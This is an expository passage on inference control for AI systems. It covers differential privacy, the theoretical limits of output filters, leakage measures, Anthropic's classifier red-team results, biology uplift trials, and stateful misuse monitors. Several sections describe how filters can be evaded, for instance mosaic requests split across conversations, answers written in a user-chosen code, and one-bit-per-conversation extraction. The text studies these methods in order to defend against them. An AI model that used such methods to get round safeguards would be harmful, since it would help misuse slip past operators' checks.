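Two people who have read different files can still combine what they learned. Brewer and Nash partly addressed this with a second rule, which stops a consultant from copying one client's secrets into files that another client's advisers can read. The rule cannot stop people from talking, and the system has no record of what they have read elsewhere. Somebody also has to define the conflict classes in advance, which is as hard as listing the sufficient sets under the keystone principle.

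### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what a release can reveal about one person, whatever the reader already knows. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, who developed it in 2006, wanted people to learn about a population from a database while protecting the individuals who contributed to it. A method of releasing data is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible outputs:

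P(output from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(output from D′ is in S)

A small ε means that changing Marta's record would hardly change the probability of any result. The ratio of a result's probabilities with the original and changed records is the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule, so the release can multiply a reader's odds about Marta's answer by at most e^ε, even if the reader knows everyone else's answers. With ε = 0.1, that factor is 1.105, so a reader who thought she was equally likely to stay or leave could become at most 52.5% confident of either.

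Changing one person's record changes a count by at most one, so a database can publish a count with a given ε by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution (a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero) with scale 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, the answer is wrong by 10 on average. That would make counts of ten musicians useless, but it would hardly matter in a city of 100,000. The noise also defeats the tracker, because Marta's answer changes the difference between the two counts by one, while the noise changes it by about 15 on average.

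A reader who asks the same question many times can average out the noise, so the database has to keep track of the total privacy loss. If it makes k releases, each with fresh noise and the same ε, the total loss is at most kε. For 100 releases at ε = 0.1 each, that bound is 10.

The advanced bound, proved by Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan in 2010, is usually lower for long series. It allows a small probability δ, which is added to the right-hand side of the definition and is roughly the chance that the limit fails. The total is then:

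ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

For 100 releases at 0.1 and a δ of one in a million, the first term is 0.1 × √(200 × 13.8), or about 5.26. The second is 10 × 0.105, or about 1.05. The total is about 6.3.

| Releases at 0.1 each | Simple addition | Advanced bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27.1 |

Simple addition gives the better limit for fewer than 35 releases. Even a total of 6.3 is weak protection, because e^6.3 is about 540, enough to raise a probability from 50% to 99.8%. Keeping the total at 1 by simple addition over 100 releases would require ε = 0.01 for each, which makes the average error in a count 100. When the total reaches the chosen limit, the database stops answering. This refusal reveals nothing about the records if the database fixed the limit and the ε for each question in advance.

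A span filter provides no such guarantee, because it doesn't limit how much a span it passes adds to what the others reveal. The addition rule applies only if each release is private given what is already out, which fresh noise ensures. The rule does not cover the two treasure cards, because the second card reuses the coin toss from the first. Quist's rule for classifiers has the same requirement, but a classifier has to rely on judgement to meet it.

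### Noise in official statistics

The U.S. Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census, as its *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) recounts. The formal guarantee was weak, because in 2021 the bureau set the total ε for the redistricting data at 19.61, and a bound of e^19.61 rules out almost nothing on its own. The reconstruction experiment is better evidence that the noise helped. When Abowd and colleagues applied the 2020 method to the 2010 data, the attack was correct for only 21.7% of the people who stood out in their blocks, about as accurate as guessing in proportion. When they swapped half of all households instead, the attack was still correct for 76.4% of those people. Removing risky cells under the 1980 census rules would have blanked out up to 87.7% of the block-level redistricting tables.

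The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned this method on 4 June 2026. Desfontaines reproduces the main provisions in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*. The Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis must prefer coarsening, such as rounding or combining groups. They may suppress figures as a last resort, but may not add noise to any statistical product. The department says it aims to give the public accurate and objective information, and noise does make counts for small places less accurate.

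In the brewery example, the county coarsened its data by combining companies in every total, but the totals together still revealed each company's staff. Coarsening can protect people if an agency checks all its tables together and publishes much less, but then the statistics are less useful. Dwork argues this in a post co-signed by six other researchers, including Abowd, who helped develop the 2020 method and so has a stake in it. APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026), from an association of data users, likewise predicts less privacy, less usable data or both. It reports that the order has already delayed the American Community Survey indefinitely. According to NC OSBM (2026), North Carolina's state budget office, the order left open which products it covers.

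### Why the guarantee does not cover hazardous knowledge

Differential privacy hides what any one person contributed to a database but, by design, still lets readers learn general facts. A reader of the Lincoln County figures, for example, can still learn that nearly everyone there is White. Hazardous technical knowledge is usually a general fact of this kind, because it remains true no matter whose records are in the database.

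A recipe assistant might be trained on 1,000 cookbooks that all explain how to make sourdough. If the training is differentially private for each cookbook, the assistant will behave almost the same when any one of them is missing, but it can still learn to make sourdough from the other 999. To keep sourdough secret, a baker would need a guarantee that covered all 1,000 books together. With ε = 0.1 for each book, the limit for the whole group is 100, which allows the assistant to reveal practically anything the books share. Lowering the group's limit to 0.1 would require an ε of 0.0001 for each book, and so much noise that the assistant would learn hardly anything from them.

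The guarantee does limit how much the assistant can reveal about a fact that appears in only one cookbook. It could similarly protect a state secret that rests on a single record, but not one that an analyst can infer from many documents. To protect a secret that can be inferred this way, the total has to measure progress towards the forbidden conclusion instead of the influence of one record. Some researchers have proposed limits of this kind on what language models leak.

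## Filtering a model's inputs and outputs for hazardous knowledge

A limit on readers' progress towards a secret is easiest to imagine when the secret is one fact, such as who wrote Marta's message. Hazardous knowledge is usually know-how, the ability to carry out a procedure with many steps. Suppose a company wants to stop a chatbot from helping anyone copy its best-selling sauce. A rival could start from the ingredients on the label and ask about quantities, start from the taste and ask what produces it, or learn how cooks make similar sauces and experiment. Under the keystone principle, the company would have to withhold a piece from every group of facts that leads to the recipe, but nobody could list all those groups for a subject as broad as cooking.

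Home cooks also have honest reasons to ask most of the rival's questions, such as how to thicken a sauce or keep it from spoiling. Cookbooks already answer these, so a refusal may delay the rival by only a few minutes. Know-how is also a matter of degree. A rival with most of the recipe may work out the rest by trial and error, and even the complete text doesn't guarantee that the sauce will turn out well.

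Honest and hazardous research overlap in the same way. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases, disclosed by Anthropic in September 2026, of scientists using its Claude chatbot for research that could also have supported weapons development.

### Limits in principle

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) asked in *LLM Censorship* whether any filter can reliably judge what a text means. They define a filter by a set P of permitted texts. The filter passes texts in P unchanged and replaces any other text with a permitted one, such as a refusal. Deciding whether a text belongs to P is difficult when that depends on its meaning instead of its wording.

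Glukhov and colleagues' first argument is about computer programs, which a chatbot can both read and write. If an operator permits or forbids programs according to what they do when run, Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no procedure can classify every program correctly, unless the operator permits all of them or none. The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, and they acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real machines. It also does not rule out a filter that correctly classifies nearly all the programs people actually submit. Virus scanners face the same difficulty, and companies use them even though they miss some viruses.

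The second argument applies to texts of limited length, but it needs three assumptions:

1. The model can rewrite its answer in any code the user specifies.
2. The user may know a code that the filter does not.
3. A coded version of a forbidden text is itself forbidden if the user can decode it.

Suppose a filter forbids a hazardous recipe but permits the sentence "The bus leaves at nine". A user might know a code that turns the recipe into that sentence, so the filter must forbid the sentence too. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted text, so the filter has to permit everything or forbid everything.

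This proof treats the possibility of a code as a reason to forbid a text. In practice the user has to tell the model which code to use, and a filter that reads both the request and the answer can look for that instruction. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the second argument does not cover such filters, and they did not study filters that use the model's internal calculations. Current systems read the request with the answer and also use those calculations. Models also don't follow codes perfectly. When Cunningham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 answer hard science questions under two disguises that testers had used, its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. Random guessing on that multiple-choice test scores 25%.

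The third argument concerns what Glukhov and colleagues call a mosaic prompt. They write a forbidden text as w = S(e₁, …, eₙ), where the e's are permitted pieces and S is the structure that joins them. A user can request each piece in a separate conversation, so the filter checks it without access to the other pieces or S. This argument relies on neither codes nor a judgement about meaning.

The user has to supply S, which may be the hardest part. If the pieces are single letters, S is effectively the full text of the recipe, and a user who already has that doesn't need a model. The danger comes from larger pieces that contain enough information to be worth requesting but still pass the filter because they look ordinary.

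In the most extreme version, the filter permits only two answers. The rival could let them stand for 0 and 1 and have the model spell out the recipe one bit per conversation. At eight bits per character, a 2,000-character recipe would take 16,000 conversations, and the model would have to encode exactly the same text in each. A filter that also read the requests could notice the scheme in any of them.

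| Argument | What it assumes | Importance in practice |
|---|---|---|
| No filter can judge every program by its behaviour | Unlimited memory, and a correct decision about every program | A worst case, though real filters will still make some mistakes |
| No filter can judge every answer by its meaning | A code unknown to the filter, and a model that follows it perfectly | A worst case, mainly for filters that see only the answer |
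| Permitted answers can add up to a forbidden one | Separate conversations, and a user who can choose and join the pieces | A practical risk if the user has that skill or a tool that supplies it |

An operator could avoid the third problem by allowing only requests and answers from an approved list and checking their combinations beforehand. But 1,000 approved answers form about 167 million groups of up to three, and the model would become little more than a lookup table. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that operators should treat filtering as a computer security problem, in which people manage risks they cannot eliminate, for example by controlling and monitoring who uses a system. The peer-reviewed version of the paper, *Position* (2024), also treats harm from combined answers as a fundamental limitation.

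### Measuring what an answer gives away

To compare filters, an operator needs to know how much the permitted answers help an adversary. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure this. It distinguishes inferential adversaries, such as the investigator who wondered about Marta, from security adversaries, who succeed only if the model produces a forbidden output. A model that never produces one defeats every security adversary, but its permitted answers may still help an inferential one.

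Suppose the rival has narrowed the sauce's secret ingredient to four spices and considers them equally likely. After several permitted questions about flavour and storage, the rival is 90% sure of the right one. The leakage is:

leakage = p_after × ln(p_after / p_before)

Here the formula gives 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.25), or about 1.15. The logarithm measures the proportional rise in confidence. On its own, it would be the same for a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% as for one from 10% to 90%, so the formula multiplies it by the final confidence.

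| Confidence before | Confidence after | Logarithm alone | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 90% | 1.28 | 1.15 |
| 10% | 90% | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 2.20 | 0.02 |
| 85% | 90% | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The last row shows that leakage depends on how sure the adversary already was. A rival who was already 85% sure learns little from the chatbot, even though its answers are just as accurate.

*Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in tests with multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects, a weaker model learned more from a filtered model's permitted answers than from trying to make it give forbidden ones. The questions were stand-ins that experts did not consider dangerous in themselves, and choosing the right option is much easier than carrying out a procedure.

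### Limiting the total

Glukhov and colleagues turn the measure into a guarantee by setting a limit ε on the average leakage from one exchange. The limit must hold for the most revealing question and for every adversary the operator considers. Only confidence in forbidden conclusions counts as leakage, so an answer that convinces the rival of the wrong spice is not a leak.

Over k exchanges, the total is at most:

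kε + D

D measures how much the answers depend on each other once the secret is fixed. If the secret fully determines every answer, or if the answers are otherwise independent, D is zero and the leakage adds up across exchanges. A hundred exchanges at ε = 0.001 then leak at most 0.1.

Neither of the two treasure cards alone changes a player's confidence, so each has a leakage of zero and kε is also zero. But a player with both cards goes from 50% to certainty, a leakage of 1 × ln 2, or about 0.69, all of which comes from D. A limit on each answer therefore protects the secret only if the operator can also show that D is small.

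The preprint also describes a mechanism that keeps the leakage below ε by withholding answers at random. It returns the model's answer with probability t and otherwise returns something harmless, such as a blank. The probability t equals ε divided by the largest average leakage that any single question could cause, capped at 1. If the most revealing question would leak 1.15 and the limit is 0.1, t is about 0.087, so the chatbot answers roughly 9% of the time. A blank reveals nothing because it appears purely at random.

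The mechanism gives an honest cook the same odds as the rival, so it also cuts the chatbot's usefulness to 9%. Holding the total to 0.1 over 100 questions would require an ε of 0.001, and the chatbot would then answer about one question in 1,150.

The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds because it limits only the average leakage. When the chatbot does answer, the rival gets the whole answer, so a limit of 0.1 still allows a 9% chance of a serious leak. The basic form of differential privacy is stricter because it limits how far any possible output can change a reader's odds. Calculating the largest possible leakage for a real chatbot would also require knowing every question and what every adversary already knows. The mechanism proves that a guarantee is possible but is not a practical design.

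### What honest users lose

Withholding at random is a crude method, and a better one might cost honest users less. Glukhov and colleagues prove that no method can avoid the cost entirely when honest and forbidden questions overlap. Under any filter that keeps leakage below ε, the information an honest user can gain from an exchange is at most the sum of three amounts:

- ε itself
- the uncertainty about the user's question that would remain for someone who knew the forbidden answer
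- the information that the exchange gives an adversary about permitted conclusions

Knowing the sauce's secret spice would not help someone who asks how long to boil rice, so the second amount is large and the limit hardly matters. A doctor treating an allergic customer may need to know exactly what the rival wants to know, in which case the second amount is zero. Unless the chatbot steers the rival towards a permitted conclusion, such as the wrong spice, the third amount is small and the doctor can learn little more than ε.

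The limit depends on the forbidden question that gives the smallest sum, so adding subjects to the forbidden list can lower the limit for honest users but never raise it. If the operator can verify the doctor's identity, it can give her fuller answers than it gives strangers. This is the kind of access control recommended in the 2023 paper.

### What current classifiers stop

Filters can still be useful without a guarantee. They can stop an adversary who asks for the recipe directly, and they make others spend time finding a way around them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get past Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers also increased compute use by 23.7% and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests.

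The newest design that Cunningham and colleagues describe reads the whole exchange and works in two stages:

1. A probe scores the exchange while the model writes its answer. The probe is a simple formula that applies learned weights to the model's internal activations, the numbers it calculates as it processes text. It costs almost nothing to run because the model has already calculated them.
2. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the request and the answer so far. This happened in about 5.5% of exchanges.
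3. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe 55% of the weight, and stops the answer if the result is too high.

The probe uses a running average, so one odd word does not trigger a refusal. The developers had labelled only complete exchanges, but the same harmless opening can lead to a harmful or a harmless answer. They therefore gave the most weight in training to the points where the probe rated the exchange most likely to be harmful, so that it could treat an opening as harmless until something harmful followed.

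Anthropic tested four designs by paying people to look for ways around them. It counted a strategy as a serious vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Relative computing cost | Serious holes found | Refusals in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
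| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two such classifiers in sequence, the cheaper one first | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Testers found only one vulnerability in the newest design, which is weak evidence that it is safer than the oldest. If both designs had the same rate of vulnerabilities as the oldest, testers would still find one or none in 198,000 attempts about 12% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer designs combined, where testers found eight vulnerabilities and the oldest design's rate predicts about 19. The comparison is still rough, because the designs protected different versions of Claude and some of the test questions changed.

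Nobody found a strategy against the newest design that answered all eight questions in that much detail. The paid testers did not find one against the two classifiers in sequence either, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. This fits the view that filters make an attack harder but not impossible.

Anthropic compares the newest design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the first generation's 0.38%, an 87% fall. The fall is only about a third when measured against the 0.073% for separate classifiers in the same study, and two of the other designs refused fewer requests.

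A filter with a low overall refusal rate can still refuse a few people often. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from a researcher working close to a forbidden subject. If the filter refused half of those requests and no others, its overall refusal rate would be 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

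*ChemGuard-MS* (2026) tested whether a classifier could tell 12 higher-risk compounds from six similar ones that served as controls, using 90 variations of the request. For most kinds of request, the classifier restricted both groups alike. Someone who counted only blocked requests would still have rated it highly.

Better models can reduce both kinds of error. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra refused fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and handled unsafe ones more safely, including severe cases in which the danger came from the wider context instead of an explicit request. This is consistent with the proof about honest users, because current systems still make mistakes that a better judge would avoid. The loss remains unavoidable for people like the doctor, who asks the same question as the rival.

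To deal with pieces requested in separate conversations, an operator still has to track users over time or keep the knowledge out of the model during training.

### How much a model adds

Blocking an answer is worthwhile only if the adversary could not easily get the same help elsewhere. Suppose cookbooks and the label raise the rival's confidence in the secret spice from 1% to 60%, and the chatbot then raises it to 70%. The chatbot's contribution is the leakage measured from 60%, which is about 0.11, rather than the leakage measured from 1%, which is about 2.97. Open sources may be enough for a skilled person, as the writer in *United States v. Progressive* showed without any model.

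Trials can measure how much models add to the internet by giving some people the internet and others the internet plus models. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, using eight sets of biology problems that people could solve at a computer. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores.

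Most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The filters may still have worked as designed, because their rules may allow questions that have many honest uses.

In practical work the advantage was much smaller. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete a series of laboratory tasks modelled on virus research. One group could use leading models with their safety classifiers turned off, and the other had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with models completed the main sequence of tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

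The trial had too few successes to rule out a considerable benefit. People with models did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups still named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

This result seems to support the argument that assembling the pieces takes skills that the pieces don't teach. But that argument also weakens the case for filters, because blocking a model's answers prevents little harm if novices fail even with an unfiltered model. Filters matter more if models do help novices succeed, but then the permitted pieces that get through also matter more.

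A later analysis suggests that poor advice caused many of the failures in the trial. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), by researchers from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, draws on the participants' chats and notebooks. For one task, the original study had counted 56 people with access to models as having requested the right materials. Many of them had requested several options, and only 33 used the right ones. Of these, 29 also used a suitable method, and 12 succeeded.

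The success rate among people who could have succeeded was therefore 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed in the laboratory anyway. The people who chose correctly may also have been more capable already, in which case 41% is too high for the rest. But models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, so a new trial could find a larger benefit.

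Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that inexperience is a weak defence because the simplest harmful route needs only basic laboratory skills. They base this on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, not on a trial. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) reviews the wider evidence and asks how far such tests are from estimating real-world risk. Volunteers working on stand-in tasks may be less determined or less skilled than a real adversary.

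An attacker also needs less skill if another model can assemble the information. In the leakage experiments, the adversary was a small model that chose the questions and combined the answers. It did this to answer multiple-choice questions, which is weak evidence that it could manage a long laboratory procedure, but anyone can now download stronger models.

An operator can use these trials to decide what to block. Refusing to explain textbook material burdens students and hardly delays an adversary. Advice on why a hazardous procedure has failed is harder to find elsewhere, and fewer honest users need it. Neither trial compared a filtered model with an unfiltered one. A third group using the filtered model would show how much of the benefit the filter removes and how much people can still put together from the answers it allows.

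## Judging requests together instead of one at a time

To notice pieces requested in separate conversations, an operator must keep a record of earlier requests and judge each new one against it. Researchers call this stateful monitoring. The Army would have needed such a record to answer requests like those in *Taylor v. Department of the Army*, and both query auditing and Brewer and Nash's rule for consultants depend on one. The operator of a language model must choose which requests to group, over what period, what to store about them, and when to act.

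### How banks add up cash

US banks already do a simple version of this. They must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) tells them to treat several transactions as one if they know that the same person is behind them. The total has to pass $10,000 within one business day, counting cash paid in and cash taken out separately. The rule is still in force in 2026, as eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, the government's online edition, shows. Suppose the treasurer of Marta's orchestra handles the takings from some concerts:

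| Transactions | What the bank counts | Report? |
|---|---|---|
| $6,000 and $5,000 paid in at two branches on Tuesday | $11,000 on Tuesday | Yes |
| $6,000 paid in on Saturday and $5,000 on Monday | $11,000 on Monday, because weekend deposits count as the next business day's | Yes |
| $6,000 paid in on Tuesday and $5,000 on Wednesday | $6,000, then $5,000 | No |
| $6,000 paid in and $5,000 withdrawn on Tuesday | $6,000 in and $5,000 out | No |

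The bank needs a known identity, a time window and shared records to do this. *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the examiners' manual from the council of US bank regulators (FFIEC), requires the report to state how the bank verified the customer's identity, for example with a driving licence number. A note saying "known customer" is not enough. All of a bank's domestic branches count as one institution, so the bank has to combine their records.

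Splitting up transactions to avoid a report is a separate offence, which partly closes the gap left by the window. The treasurer's deposits on Tuesday and Wednesday are lawful if the money came from concerts on different days, but not if she divided one evening's takings to stay under the limit, and the amounts alone don't show which she did.

The operator's task is harder than the bank's for two reasons. A bank can simply add up dollars, but an operator can't add up facts the same way, because a repeated fact reveals nothing new and two particular facts can reveal more than ten others. The rule also requires only a report, which the bank can file after accepting the money, while an operator has to judge a request before answering because it can't take the answer back.

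### Which requests to group

The smallest useful group of requests is a conversation. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) compares scoring each user message alone with scoring it together with the user's earlier messages. Including the earlier messages cut the share of harmful conversations missed from 6.3% to 4.2%, and the share of harmless ones flagged from 51.2% to 22.0%. The large fall in false alarms is plausible because earlier messages often explain why someone is asking. But the percentages imply a small test, probably with 82 harmless conversations. Few services could tolerate flagging more than a fifth of harmless conversations.

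Agent sessions can be very long, so having a second language model check each step is expensive. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations at every token and carries information forward through the session. It caught 93.1% of the harmful parts of test sessions, while a language model reading the text caught 72.7%, with both set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions. Running the classifier on an extra processor slowed the service's output by 0.6%.

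The operator can connect separate conversations by grouping them by account. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) built a test for this in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They wanted questions that well-guarded models refuse, that weak unguarded models get wrong, and that capable models could answer if they didn't refuse. Only about 1% of their machine-written candidates met all three conditions, which left 50 questions on biology and 15 on cybersecurity. A model broke these questions into harmless-looking parts, and did the same to control questions that models normally answer.

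The researchers first had Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, judge each part alone. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. Llama Guard scored 0.60, and 0.76 after training on examples from the same test.

Their stateful defence stores the 30 requests from each account that the trained classifier rates as most suspicious, and a model reads them together to judge the user. With the trained Llama Guard as the reader, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. With the larger Llama 3 70B it rose from 0.71 to 0.86, so the history was more useful to a model that could reason about it. At 0.86, the detector still ranks a harmless user above a harmful one in 14% of pairs. False alarms also rose considerably when harmful requests were a small part of a user's history.

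Thousands of people may share a company account. Banks add up the cash deposited for a firm, no matter who deposits it. If an operator combined an account's questions in the same way, it might find every piece of a dangerous subject in a large hospital's account, even though no doctor there had asked about more than one piece.

Some services don't know who their users are. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, therefore group requests from the whole service by meaning. TwinGate uses two encoders, which are models that turn a text into a list of numbers:

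1. The first encoder represents the literal meaning of a request. If a nearly identical request has come in before, TwinGate repeats its earlier decision.
2. Otherwise, TwinGate uses the second encoder, whose training places parts of the same harmful goal close together even when they are about different things.
3. TwinGate blocks the request if any stored request is close enough to it by this second measure.

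In tests on new goals, TwinGate blocked at least one part of more than 76% of the harmful goals, and it blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. In one comparison, the first block came on average between the second and third parts, after the user had received one or two answers. However, TwinGate can refuse someone because a stranger asked a related question earlier. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.2% per request gives a harmless user who makes 100 requests an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block, if the errors are independent.

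### How far back to look

A longer window catches slower attempts, but it also gives harmless users more time to collect every piece by accident. Suppose the sauce company's recipe can be worked out from answers on four topics, and each month one user in ten asks about any given topic. If the topics are independent, the chance that a harmless user asks about all four is:

- 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000, within a month
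- (1 − 0.9¹²)⁴, or about 27%, within a year

Among ten million users, that is 1,000 people in a month and about 2.7 million in a year. If only one user in 100 asked about each topic in a month, about one in 6,000 would ask about all four in a year. A long window is therefore practical only for pieces that few honest users need. Interests also overlap, so keen cooks would collect all four sooner than this calculation suggests.

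Storage can also limit the window. One of TwinGate's processors could hold about six million requests, a limit that a service receiving 1,000 requests a second would reach in 100 minutes. Merging similar requests saves space, and TwinGate still worked well when it stored only a quarter as many entries as there were requests.

### What to store

Keeping the full history does not guarantee better detection. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compares three ways of having the same language model read histories. The table gives results for a set of attacks designed to be hard to recognise from single sessions.

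| What the model reads | Attacks found, out of 26 | Ordinary histories flagged, out of 14 | Harmless histories that resemble attacks flagged, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| The whole history | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| A selection of up to 50 messages | 19 | 0 | 3 |

The whole history fitted easily within the model's input limit, but the model missed half of the attacks, probably because the relevant messages were hard to find among the others. The selection design Azarafrooz proposes left out much of the harmless material. The test is too small to give reliable rates. For example, three false alarms in 14 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 51%.

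*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) stores a checklist for each user instead of the user's messages. Experts first list the components that each harmful goal requires. After every session, a language model reads the assistant's answers and ticks the components they supplied. The system adds these ticks to the user's earlier ones and flags the user when a set share of any goal's components has been ticked. Repeated requests and harmless sessions add no ticks.

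This resembles listing the sufficient sets under the keystone principle, and it likewise misses any combination that the experts did not foresee. Isak and Dressman tested it on 336 cases, half of them harmful. Their published percentages imply these counts:

| Method | Harmful cases found, out of 168 | Harmless cases flagged, out of 168 |
|---|---|---|
| Judging each session separately | 75 | 3 |
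| Reading the 20 most suspicious messages | 121 | 7 |
| Checklist | 126 | 6 |

Both methods that combine sessions found far more harmful cases than judging each session separately. The checklist beat the selected messages by only five cases, too few to show that it is better. The test also covered only two kinds of harm.

### When to act

In principle, an operator could measure a user's total leakage as Glukhov and colleagues propose and act when it passes a limit, but nobody can calculate this for real users. Monitors use suspicion scores or counts instead, and the operator has to set the limit for these.

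Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested whether monitors raise the alarm at the right time. They had a language model write conversations in which an agent carries out a harmful task in parts. They counted an alarm as well timed if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the action that completed the task. Each monitor could flag at most 10% of harmless conversations.

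| What the monitor does | Harmful conversations flagged | Flagged at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| Judges the agent's current message alone | 78% | 33% |
| Reads the conversation and judges the tasks together | 96% | 17% |
| Reads the conversation and judges the agent's current action | 94% | 43% |
| Picks out relevant quotations, then judges those | 93% | 50% |

Reading the conversation helped the monitors recognise harmful tasks, but most of the badly timed alarms came too early, often during preparatory steps that did no direct harm. The timing figures are also optimistic because the researchers chose the alarm thresholds on the same data. When they chose the thresholds on separate data, the figures fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

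Early alarms are less of a problem when the danger is knowledge, because the operator wants to stop before giving out the last piece. But they also interrupt people who would never have asked for that piece. In another test, the agent refused at the first harmful step, but with most of the models tried, monitors that judged its actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations.

### Ten malicious users among ten million

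Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a service has ten million users, ten of them malicious, and its monitor flags 90% of the malicious users and 0.1% of the others. It then flags nine malicious users and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one alert in 1,100 identifies a malicious user.

The monitor has still helped. It has raised the odds that a flagged user is malicious by a factor of 900 (0.9 ÷ 0.001), from a starting point of one in a million. Banning every flagged account would be indefensible, but the alerts show reviewers where to look. Suppose each further check keeps 90% of the malicious users it receives and clears 99% of the harmless ones:

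| Stage | Malicious users left | Harmless users left | Share who are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10 | 9,999,990 | 0.0001% |
| After the monitor | 9 | about 10,000 | 0.09% |
| After a second check | 8.1 | about 100 | 7.5% |
| After a third check | 7.3 | about 1 | 88% |

Reviewing the monitor's alerts by hand, at ten minutes each, would take nearly 1,700 hours. An automated second check would reduce this to about 18 hours. But every stage misses some malicious users, and no later check can recover them.

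The table assumes that the checks make independent mistakes, but a second model that reads the same history might be misled by the same coincidence, such as a toxicology student's revision questions. A reviewer who learns something new, for example where the user works, is more likely to correct the mistake. Until then, the operator can respond mildly, perhaps by asking for more information or limiting answers on one subject.

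A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is also hard to achieve. The checklist in *Magnet* flagged 3.6% of harmless cases, which would be about 357,000 of the ten million users. Some of those cases were failed attacks, so the rate for ordinary users may be lower. But even a monitor that flagged none of 168 harmless cases could have a true rate of up to 1.8%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless users with no false alarms. The rate must also be stated for a given period, because a monitor that wrongly flagged a different 0.1% of users every month would flag about 119,000 harmless users in a year.

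### The privacy cost

When a false alarm is reviewed, a stranger may read a harmless person's conversations, which can include medical or legal questions. For this reason, Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as a surveillance mechanism. People who know that an operator keeps their history may also avoid asking sensitive questions.

A user's request history is a collection of harmless-looking pieces about one person, like the searches that led reporters to Thelma Arnold. Removing the account names would therefore not protect users if an operator's records leaked. Requiring verified identities, as banks do, would make grouping requests by user more reliable but put a name on every record.

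Operators can reduce this privacy risk by storing less. A checklist contains no messages, although its ticks can still reveal a sensitive interest. A reviewer can't tell from a tick alone whether the monitor made a mistake, so the operator has to keep the conversation for a while or accept decisions that nobody can check. The buffer that Brown and colleagues propose holds only 30 requests, but these are likely to include some of the user's most sensitive ones. Deleting records sooner protects privacy but makes slow attempts harder to notice.

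### When the assistant does the combining

Sometimes the assistant combines the pieces for the user. Suppose the orchestra's assistant can read the players' calendar, which has the date of the conductor's party, and the booking list, which has the boathouse. It may use both to help the players but should not tell the conductor what they imply together. Document permissions can't enforce that limit because the assistant is allowed to read both, but the organisers know which conclusion they want to protect and can check its answers for it, however it is worded.

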